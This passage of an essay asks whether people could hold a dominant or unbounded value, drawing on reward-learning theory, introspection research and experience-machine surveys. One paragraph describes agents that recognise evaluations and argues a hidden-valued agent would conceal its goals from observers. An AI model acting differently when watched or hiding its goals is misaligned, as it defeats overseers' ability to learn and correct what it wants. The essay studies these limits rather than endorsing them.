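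Nobody can run this test on people with real prizes, since the prize would have to be something like a galaxy. We can only ask people what they would choose, and their answers are weak evidence. Someone who imagines having ten thousand times her present resources will probably picture more houses than she could live in. She may then say the prize would add little, only because she hasn't thought of what else she could do with it. She may also refuse the gamble because losing everything would leave her children with nothing, and she thinks she has no right to risk that, whatever the prize.

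Attitudes to risk also distort the thresholds. In a theory that Beckstead and Thomas take from the philosopher Lara Buchak, a person weighs a prize by a function r(p) of its probability instead of by p. If r(p) = p², the agent whose values add demands a chance of about 10% instead of 1%. But a person who weighs probabilities at face value and thinks the prize is only ten times as good as what she has would also demand 10%. Enough bets with different odds and prizes could distinguish the two people in principle, if people answered consistently.

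People's stated preferences are often unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann collect some of the evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. In another, the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of bets on which many people's choices violate expected utility theory, and found that people disagreed about which choice was rational. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. If people are this inconsistent about modest sums of money, we can hardly tell from their answers about galaxies whether they have a dominant value.

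### Recovering goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied the general problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and tries to recover the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of these is always the function that assigns zero to everything, because it makes all policies equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy earns more than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero function,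 but gives no reason to assign any particular value to outcomes that none of the policies could reach.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains open when the observer has unlimited data. They mostly consider agents who usually choose well but make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Part of the ambiguity is harmless. One can add to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′ the amount

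γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state (zero at states where the process ends) and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Over a whole history these additions cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting point, so they never alter what the agent should do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this as the limit of what one can learn from expert behaviour.

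Other ambiguities matter for the alien. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach are completely free, which is the formal version of the missing menu option. They also prove that behaviour fixes only the average reward of an action over its possible results. Suppose the alien founds a research institute that has one chance in a million of producing a universe of orgasmium. His willingness to do so shows that founding it is worth, say, 1 to him on average. He might enjoy running institutes, and get 1 whatever happens. Or he might get nothing from the institute and 1,000,000 from the rare success. His behaviour is the same in both cases. But if a machine makes success certain, the first founder still gets 1 and the second gets 1,000,000. Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. If the consequences of actions change between the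 setting where an observer learned the reward and the setting where he uses it, the learned reward may be almost arbitrary wherever they changed. (They note that this depends on letting rewards vary with the result of an action as well as with the action itself.)

An observer who can change the odds learns more. If the institute's chance of success doubles, founding it becomes twice as attractive to the alien who wants orgasmium but no more attractive to the one who enjoys institutes. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data from several environments. They also show that choices between lotteries over whole histories reveal how much better one history is than another, up to a choice of scale. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner similarly puts another agent into different environments to narrow down that agent's reward. These methods are more systematic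 versions of the gamble test and share its limit, since an observer can learn nothing about histories that cannot happen, even from the lotteries in Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

Within that limit, inference from behaviour can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It also describes how economists predicted the effects of car taxes that Denmark had hardly ever tried. In both cases the prediction concerned new combinations of things people already choose between, such as price, time and distance. The alien's neighbours can't predict his response to orgasmium this way, because it isn't a new combination of things they have seen him choose.

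### When the agent may be irrational

The gamble test and most of these methods assume that the agent chooses at least roughly rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which

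p(R) = π.

For any reward R, some planner p produces the observed behaviour π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. So a neighbour who declines a long shot may be a rational human, or an alien who is bad at handling small probabilities. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Even if the alien filled the universe with orgasmium, an observer could describe this as a human's terrible mistake.

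Simplicity doesn't identify the right pair of planner and reward, even though a planner that ignores its input looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Every pair that fits has to generate π, so none can be much simpler than π itself. But a few extra lines of code turn π into a trivial pair, which says that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and always takes the largest immediate reward. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person who pursues R competently from one who pursues the exact opposite and always chooses the worst means, because two minus signs turn one description into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but did not prove, that any description we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the trivial ones, since it has to specify every human bias in detail. If so, simplicity favours the trivial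 descriptions. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable description is tied with them, and simplicity still can't single it out.

Preferring simpler explanations also gives odd results for dominant values. The alien's neighbours would leave out orgasmium because it explains nothing they have seen. Yet they would favour 0.0001y over an otherwise identical value that levels off at 100 billion, only because the formula without a ceiling is shorter.

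People judge one another's wants with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and which choices count as mistakes. One might be that a man who seems content with his friends and his music wants nothing vastly different. This assumption works well with other people, if they are as we think they are, but it would fail with the alien.

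Recent work has relaxed some of the usual assumptions, but it still has to make some. Earlier methods often treat the person's way of acting as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, as anyone who suddenly controlled a galaxy would be.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known measure of success. It has learned exactly how well both work on ordinary patients, and now it must treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. They construct two models of the disease that fit all of the ordinary data equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds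 with 20% of the new patients and the second with 80%; in the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice. They also derive a condition for ruling out a choice in a new situation, but it can never hold if that situation had no chance of arising in the old environment. The alien's neighbours are worse off than the observer in this example, because they don't know what he wants either.

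An agent may also know that someone is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard results on recovering goals assume that an agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is collecting data, so they no longer apply once it can recognise an evaluation. The alien has a strong motive to recognise one, because most people would try to stop him if they knew what he wanted. Accepting a revealing gamble could therefore ruin his chance of getting it. If exposure would lower the probability of orgasmium by more than one in a million, staying hidden is worth more to him than his whole human life, and he should turn down a neighbour's offer of a galaxy even when the offer is hypothetical.

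## Could a person find a dominant value by introspection?

The alien's neighbours have to infer what he wants, but he can introspect. Dai could too, yet he remained unsure whether a few of his own values would determine the far future.

A person may have a desire he hasn't noticed, which closer attention might reveal. He may be unable to predict what he would want from something he has never encountered, such as control of a galaxy, though imagination or experience might improve his prediction. Or he may have no settled preference about galaxies and form one only when somebody asks. In that case, none of these methods can uncover the preference, because it doesn't exist yet.

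### Desires that escape notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against self-knowledge. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the cues as a reason, and said that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

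Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, and are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. They acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that the cues may have been only one of several causes, in which case a student who named another was correct.

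The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were wrong about why. That kind of mistake matters even to someone who wants to know what she values and doesn't care where her values came from, because whether freedom is a terminal value for her or only a means to pleasure depends on why she wants it. "Because it makes me happy" is a plausible reason for wanting almost anything, so she could sincerely give it every time and come to believe that all her values reduce to pleasure when they don't.

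Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked them what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. So a person can change her mind without noticing, and her memory is a poor check on whether she has always held her current values.

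Choice blindness seems to go further, because it suggests people can be wrong about what they have just chosen. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of female faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% still went undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people's reasons for swapped faces were about as certain, specific and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Other researchers have found the effect in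 consumer and moral choices, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes it as widely replicated.

However, many participants in these replications may have noticed the swaps and said nothing, as Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the picture they had rejected on eight of 30 trials. People objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which pairs they had swapped, and participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even on trials when they said nothing, which suggests surprise.

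A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave weaker support. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time, though their pupils again widened. Grassi and colleagues concede that later memory is an indirect measure, and that people may respond differently to a card trick performed face to face. Still, they show that we can't assume everyone who stays silent has missed the swap. They also cite evidence that people catch more swaps when they care about the subject. In one earlier study, participants noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams.

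The most direct test of whether people know how they weigh different attributes suggests that they know fairly well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers separately estimated the weights that best explained their choices. For the average participant, the correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A group of 147 decision scientists who were given a description of the homes task predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

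Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering their own choices, as an outsider who saw those choices could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people the same choices and paid them for accurate guesses. These observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is good evidence that people know something about their own weights that observers can't learn from seeing their choices, although this knowledge may draw on memories and beliefs about themselves as well as introspection.

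About half of the participants in the studies of homes decided by a single attribute. Their choices look like lexical priority, but they don't show that the participants value a big kitchen above everything else in life. Using only one attribute saves effort when there are nine to compare a hundred times. Someone who says that only one thing mattered to her may therefore be accurately describing how she decided but greatly overstating how much she values that thing.

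The experiment provides little evidence about an attribute that never varied. The alien could describe perfectly how he chooses between flats without mentioning orgasmium. But he would surely know about his desire for it, since a desire worth a million times everything else in his life would be hard to overlook once he had thought of its object. A scalable value is easier to miss. The agent who valued each unit spent on happy beings at 0.0001 would be almost indifferent between options that differ by a few units, and people who are almost indifferent are the most likely to accept a swapped picture or change their minds. She could easily overlook this value, even though she would spend nearly everything she had on it if she were rich enough.

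The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people reliably know even their present experience. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he points out that most people believe they see a wide area clearly. But if they stare straight ahead while someone brings in a playing card from the side, they can't identify it until it is nearly in front of them. He also describes his wife telling him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, yet he thinks she is usually right. If a person can miss her own anger, she may well misjudge which of two desires is stronger. In both examples, though, evidence from outside introspection corrects the mistake. There is no such evidence about what a person would do with a galaxy, because nobody has faced that choice and the people who know her have seen only her everyday behaviour.

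### Predicting a desire for something new

Psychologists who study affective forecasting compare how people expect to feel after an event with how they feel when it happens. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their tenure decision. The professors expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for several years. But former colleagues who had been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

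Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error in such studies came from the questions. Researchers often asked people how they would feel about an event, and later asked how they felt in general. People predicted much better when both questions asked about their feelings about the event. Wilson and Gilbert disagreed and maintained that people do overestimate the impact of events.

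People overestimate how much an event will affect them partly because they concentrate on it and forget the rest of their lives. In a study of football fans, Wilson and colleagues found that students made less extreme predictions about the effect of a win or a defeat if they had first written down what else they would be doing that week. A person who imagines a universe full of love or bliss may likewise find for a moment that nothing else matters, because she isn't thinking of anything else.

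Even perfect forecasts of feeling wouldn't settle what someone values. A person may know that a drug would make them very happy and still not want it. The philosopher David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) distinguishes valuing from desiring. To value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who desires the haze his drug produces but wishes he didn't does not value it. Lewis then proposes that something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it after the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A person can test for a value by imagining as completely and vividly as they can what it would be like to have the thing, and seeing whether they want to want it.

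On this account, a person could have a dominant value without currently having any desire that introspection could detect. Someone who has never heard of orgasmium may be disposed to value it enormously if she ever imagined it properly. Lewis accepted that nobody can be sure of having imagined something fully enough, and he recommended trying hard and treating the result as fallible evidence.

Lewis's test would be hard to apply to orgasmium. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argued that a person can't know what Vegemite tastes like until she has tasted it or something close to it. The same is presumably true of a pleasure far beyond any that a human brain has produced, so she might fail to value orgasmium because she had imagined something much milder. Even if she could imagine one blissful creature, she would learn little about how she would rank a trillion of them.

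Giving her the experience would remove the need to imagine it, but the pleasure might produce a craving, as a drug does. Lewis's theory can discount a craving that she wishes to be rid of. The theory is harder to apply if the pleasure also makes her glad to have the craving, because it would then be hard to tell whether the experience had revealed a value or produced one.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

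A third possibility is that there is nothing for the person to discover. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave an early reason to think so in 1971, using pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high probability of a small prize, and the other a lower probability of a larger one, such as a 99% chance of $4 against a one in three chance of $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to give up the riskier one. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on the question. Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference when they have to state one, using whatever features of the question stand out.

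Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a more striking case in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006). They asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered money to attend, and the second asked to be paid. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. Anyone who saw only one group's answers would have inferred a steady preference for or against poetry, but the first question had apparently determined which preference the students showed.

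Whether a preference is positive or negative matters a great deal if the value is scalable. In the two-value example, a smaller positive constant only delays the point at which the agent spends on happy beings, but with a slightly negative constant it would never make any. So if people's attitudes to some good that never levels off are as easily reversed as the students' attitude to poetry, the wording of a question could decide whether that good fills the universe or is absent from it.

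Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The same three researchers had earlier found that mentioning an arbitrary sum at the start strongly influenced how much payment people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated that experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that many studies have also reported that people like an option more after choosing it. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the usual method would produce this result even if choosing didn't change people's preferences. A first rating is only a rough measure of liking, so the choice gives further evidence of what the person already liked.

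The findings about poetry and noise don't apply to everything people want. No experimenter could get parents to pay for their child to be ill by asking the right question first. People construct preferences mostly for things that they have rarely thought about and that have no usual price, which describes galaxies better than children. A person may be certain that she values her friends and her freedom without there being any fact in her mind about how a million friendships compare with a planet of bliss. In that case, Dai would be right to be uncertain, and he could answer his question only by deciding what to prefer.

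### People who say that one thing outweighs the rest

Some people claim there is something they would give up everything else for. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, quotes two of them. Bertrand Russell wrote that he had sought love because it brings such ecstasy that he would often have given up "all the rest of life for a few hours of this joy". Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described a happiness so strong that for a few seconds of it "one could give up ten years of life, perhaps all of life".

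Taken literally, these are enormous ratios. If Russell had 40 years left and would have traded them for three hours of ecstasy, he valued an hour of ecstasy at more than 100,000 ordinary hours. Dostoevsky's ten years for five seconds is a ratio of about sixty million to one, well above the ratio invented for the alien.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating, and doubt that either would have died a decade earlier for another such experience. Nobody offered them the trade, so we can't check their words against what they would have chosen. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a preliminary survey in which people compared the two most intense experiences of their lives. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. Intensity isn't the same as worth, and many people gave much higher ratios, but a factor of two is far smaller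 than sixty million.

Even if both men had meant exactly what they wrote, they would not have shared the alien's values. Russell describes what he would give up for a few hours of ecstasy, and Dostoevsky for a few seconds. Neither says that he would give up as much again to repeat the experience, or that he would want the universe to contain as much ecstasy as possible. A person can value a peak experience above ten years of life and feel, after having it, that once was enough. In the prologue to his autobiography, where the passage appears, Russell names love, the search for knowledge and pity for human suffering as the passions that governed his life.

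Psychologists have studied a more common kind of absolute claim. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca examined values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. Some respondents said, for instance, that no benefit could justify destroying a natural forest. If such answers are literally true, these people give forests lexical priority.

Baron and Spranca also found that people with protected values tend to say the amount of damage doesn't matter, so destroying a small forest is as wrong as destroying a large one. They often object mainly to taking part in the destruction. Such a value is more like a rule against an action than a quantity to increase. A machine that inherited it would refuse to cut down trees but would have no reason to plant as many as possible. So even a value that nothing outweighs can leave nearly all resources to other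 values.

Many of these claims also turn out not to be absolute. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner asked people who had declared a value untradeable to think of cases in which the benefit of giving some of it up might be great enough. Many then withdrew the claim. People were also readier to accept a trade if the harm to the protected value was small or improbable and the benefit large. Someone who gave the value a large but finite weight would behave this way, whereas someone who gave protecting a forest lexical priority would refuse even the smallest risk to it in exchange for curing every disease.

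Philip Tetlock offers an explanation of why people make the claim. He and his colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars to save a dying boy or to meet the hospital's other needs. Participants thought badly of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they respected him more if he took a long time. Most people learn early that weighing a life against money looks monstrous, so they refuse to do it and sincerely say they never would. Tetlock also found that opposition to trades such as a market in organs softened when he presented them as a way to save lives, so the refusal had partly been a response to the mention of money.

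Research on constructed preferences gives us reason to be cautious about treating the second answer as what these people really valued, because an experimenter who asks for counterexamples also influences the answer. Some respondents may have corrected an overstatement, while others may have given in to an argument they would reject the next day. In either case, a person's statement that she would never trade something is poor evidence that she wouldn't.

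### Greenberg's method

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, has developed a method for finding one's own terminal values, which Clearer Thinking (2018) calls intrinsic values. To test whether something is an intrinsic value, a person imagines it without any of its effects. In *Intrinsic Values* (Greenberg 2018), a talk to effective altruists, banknotes that hyperinflation has made useless fail this test, while a pleasurable experience passes. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023) adds an exercise in which one person keeps asking another why she values something. For example, when a violinist says she plays to express emotions she can't put into words, her friend asks why she values that.

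The exercise depends on the kind of answer that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. A person can answer each "why" with a plausible reason, and someone who has read some philosophy will have such reasons ready. Greenberg is aware of this danger. He has heard people say that they cultivate friendships to improve the world, or have fun only to avoid burning out, and he doesn't believe them. He thinks they are presenting their real values as means to the one or two values that their friends accept or that fit their theories.

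He therefore also uses pairs of imaginary worlds. In the first pair, each world has three people. World A contains 30 units of happiness, all held by one person, and world B contains 29.9 units divided equally. In the second pair, everyone has 30 units in world A, because a machine convinces them that they are constantly winning the Nobel Prize, and 29.9 units in world B, where their beliefs are mostly true. In the third pair, world A is slightly happier than world B because somebody brutally harmed a great many people to make it happier.

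Anyone who prefers world B in any of these pairs values something besides total happiness, so the method is a good test of whether a person's values reduce to happiness. Choosing B also limits how much weight that person can give happiness, since they gave up a tenth of a unit of it for something else. Greenberg once believed that all his values for the world at large reduced to the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. After more reflection, he decided that he had misunderstood his own mind, and that he also valued true belief and not doing great harm in order to help. His earlier claim was sincere but, if he is right now, false. His later claim also rests on introspection, though he tested it with cases designed to separate happiness from other values.

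Greenberg and Ace, in an essay on the EA Forum, generalise from such cases. They think it very likely that nobody values only the sum of happiness minus suffering, even though some utilitarians say they do. They ask readers who say this whether they would really let someone they love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. A strict utilitarian should, because the expected number of strangers spared is 1.01. They also argue that natural selection would have eliminated a purely utilitarian brain. This is a fair argument against reduction, but it doesn't apply to the alien. He looks after himself and his friends like everyone else, and selection can't remove a desire that has no effect on survival or reproduction.

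One of their readers disagreed, replying that on reflection everything comes down to pleasure, and that it is irrational to prefer anything else, such as sitting and counting blades of grass without enjoying it. He and Greenberg are partly answering different questions. Greenberg asks what a person's brain treats as valuable, while the reader asks what is good, and he could admit to many contrary desires without changing his answer. His reply is therefore weak evidence about his psychology. But it shows that someone who sincerely claims to have one value may keep making that claim after every test of this kind, because he treats each failure as a mistake to correct.

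The alien can be detected only if one of the options includes orgasmium. In Greenberg's three pairs of worlds, the alien would choose as a human does, because none of the worlds contains any. Greenberg and Ace do offer one suitable comparison, between a world of tiny, mindless robots in constant orgasm and a slightly less happy world of intelligent beings with goals of their own. The alien would immediately choose the robots, and most human readers presumably would not. So with the right question, an honest person can discover that she heavily values something she has never been able to obtain. But the method provides no way to find that question, and if her dominant value is for something nobody has thought of, none of the tests on the list will reveal it.

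Scalable values require a further change, because Greenberg's worlds come in only one size. Suppose that someone values happiness at 0.0001 per unit without limit, and that a world in which people's beliefs are true is worth 1 to her however many people live in it. In the second pair of worlds, choosing truth costs 0.1 units of happiness per person. In a world of N people she therefore loses

0.1 × N × 0.0001 = 0.00001N,

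which is less than 1 as long as N is below 100,000. She prefers the truthful world up to that size and the Nobel Prize machine above it. If what she values is each person's having true beliefs, the worth of truth also grows with N, and she never switches. Asking the same question about worlds of different sizes could in principle distinguish the two cases. In practice, her answer for a hundred billion people may be the same as for a hundred only because large numbers make so little impression.

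Greenberg's other tools provide even less information about scale. In his survey of 60 possible intrinsic values, 74% of an American sample counted their own happiness as one, 63% being loved by others, and 60% people's being kind to each other. Among effective altruists, 44% included believing true things. He advises treating all of these results with a lot of caution, because many people misunderstand the question. The figures show how many people hold each value, but not what they would give up for it. Clearer Thinking also asks people to rate the importance of each value from one to five, where one is "slightly important" and five is "incredibly important". The alien would have to give orgasmium a five, but he might well give his friends a five too, so his ratings might not show which he values more. Clearer Thinking reports that a guest on Greenberg's podcast had no trouble with the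 test until it stumped him by asking for the most important of about 40 values.

Greenberg sometimes treats valuing a thing for its own sake as the same as wanting as much of it as possible. In his talk, he describes intrinsic values as things we want there to be more of in the world. He suggests that kittens playing with yarn are probably not an intrinsic value, because we wouldn't want to spread them over the whole universe. But few people would want to spread their own marriage over the whole universe either, and many value it for its own sake. Someone who applied his advice strictly would cross every satiable value off her list and conclude that only scalable ones had ever mattered to her.

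## When people are offered pleasure, do they give up everything else?

Pleasure is the alien's dominant value, and it is easier to test than most other values that might dominate in humans. Philosophers have imagined a machine that offers a lifetime of pleasure, and researchers have asked people whether they would plug in. Neuroscientists have also let animals and a few patients electrically stimulate parts of their own brains that seemed to produce pleasure. The results appear to conflict at first, because most people say they would refuse the machine, but some rats that could press a lever for stimulation stopped eating.

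### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose the experiences in advance and then forget that you had chosen them. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He thought we want to do certain things as well as feel as if we were doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. He also thought we want contact with a reality that people didn't design.

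His target was hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. People's refusal doesn't by itself refute that theory, since people can want things that aren't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which contact with reality may matter to so many people because it really is valuable. This objection doesn't affect the question of whether people are like the alien, because that depends on what they want.

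If someone's values reduced to her own pleasure, she would plug in. She would also plug in if her own pleasure had lexical priority over everything else. If she only gives it a large finite weight, her refusal limits how large the weight can be. Suppose that living in the real world is worth v to her, that the machine would give her D more units of pleasure than her real life, and that each unit is worth w. If she understands the offer and refuses it,

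wD < v,

so a unit of pleasure is worth less to her than v/D. The surveys disagree about how many people who refuse have understood the offer.

### What people say they would choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Professional philosophers answered similarly in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, where 77% of the 1,642 who answered leaned towards staying out and 13% towards entering. The question was only "would you enter?", and Bourget and Chalmers explain in *Editors' thoughts* that they left readers to fill in the details.

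Many people imagine the details of the experience machine wrongly. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's survey had rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine wouldn't work. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told them to set these aside. In the original version, people leave the tank briefly every two years to choose new experiences, and 9% of those who refused said something to the effect that this would be depressing, which is a hedonist's reason for refusing. Philosophers do no better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found in 2018 that such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

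Refusal may also come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. In his vignette (quoted in part in McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine*, 2022), you learn that you have been living in an experience machine because somebody connected you by mistake. You can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life. De Brigard varied what he told each group of 24 students about that life. When it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When he gave no description, 46% stayed, and when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half stayed. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer.

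The Monaco result supports hedonism less than it seems to. Someone who cared only about pleasure should leave the machine for a more pleasant life, and someone who cared about reality should leave too, so neither motive explains why half of the students chose to stay. They may have stayed out of inertia, but leaving would also have meant losing everyone they knew. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this difference from Nozick's scenario exaggerates the apparent status quo bias. The groups were also very small. With 24 students, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 30% and 70%.

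Weijers tried to write a scenario without these distractions. In it, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now settle in one place for good. Respondents say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and friends and assuming that the machine always works. This time 55% of 77 students chose the machine. In a conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes about 16 percentage points of the shift to removing irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to balancing the status quo.

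But Boris would have a far more enjoyable life in the machine, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Someone who values both reality and pleasure, but gives pleasure more weight, could well choose the machine for him. So Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy, and put it to 81 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Of these, 73 chose reality and 8 chose the machine. If they had cared only about Boris's happiness, they should have been indifferent, and about half should have chosen each option.

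The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The bigger problem is that Boris doesn't have to give up any pleasure for reality. Even someone who thinks reality probably has no value should then choose it, in case it does. Rowland's result is therefore fairly good evidence that most people don't value pleasure alone, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

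Other experiments changed what people would lose. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that offered pleasurable experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill changes how a person feels about the world without replacing the world. Someone who takes the pill can therefore keep her friends and her work. Weijers offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine with far more enjoyable experiences and no illness, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and could no longer be contacted. Of these, 68% accepted. Apparently, many people who refuse the machine do so because they don't want to leave their family and friends.

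In the first of these two surveys, people who had felt depressed in the past week accepted more often, as did people interested in virtual reality. Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for it, so some of these links may be due to chance. But the link with depression makes sense, because a person whose real life is painful has more to gain from the machine and perhaps less to lose.

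In a recent experiment without machines, reported in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants choose for another person whose beliefs might be false. Of the participants, 42% chose as if his welfare did not depend on his beliefs, 22% as if it depended only on them, and 29% as if both his beliefs and the facts mattered. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists register their experiments, describes what appears to be the same study. A participant called Alex wants two books with genuine handwritten notes from their authors. A second set has fake notes that he could never tell apart from the real ones. Other participants decide how much of his bonus he should lose to get the genuine set. Anyone who cares only about how Alex feels should take nothing from him. This is a better test than an imaginary tank because it involves real money and doesn't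 require anyone to believe in impossible technology, but the stakes are only a few dollars and a pair of economics books.

Leaving aside Rowland's survey, in which the machine offered no extra pleasure, the share of people who choose the machine ranges from 13% to 68% when the alternative isn't a prison, and reaches 87% when it is. This wide variation suggests that many respondents had no settled preference before they read the question, and it makes any single refusal a poor estimate of the limit v/D. But those who accept haven't shown that they would give up everything else for pleasure either. Weijers told respondents to ignore their families and society, and the machine would still give them the experience of love and achievement, so contact with reality was the main thing they had left to trade for pleasure.

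### Levers and electrodes

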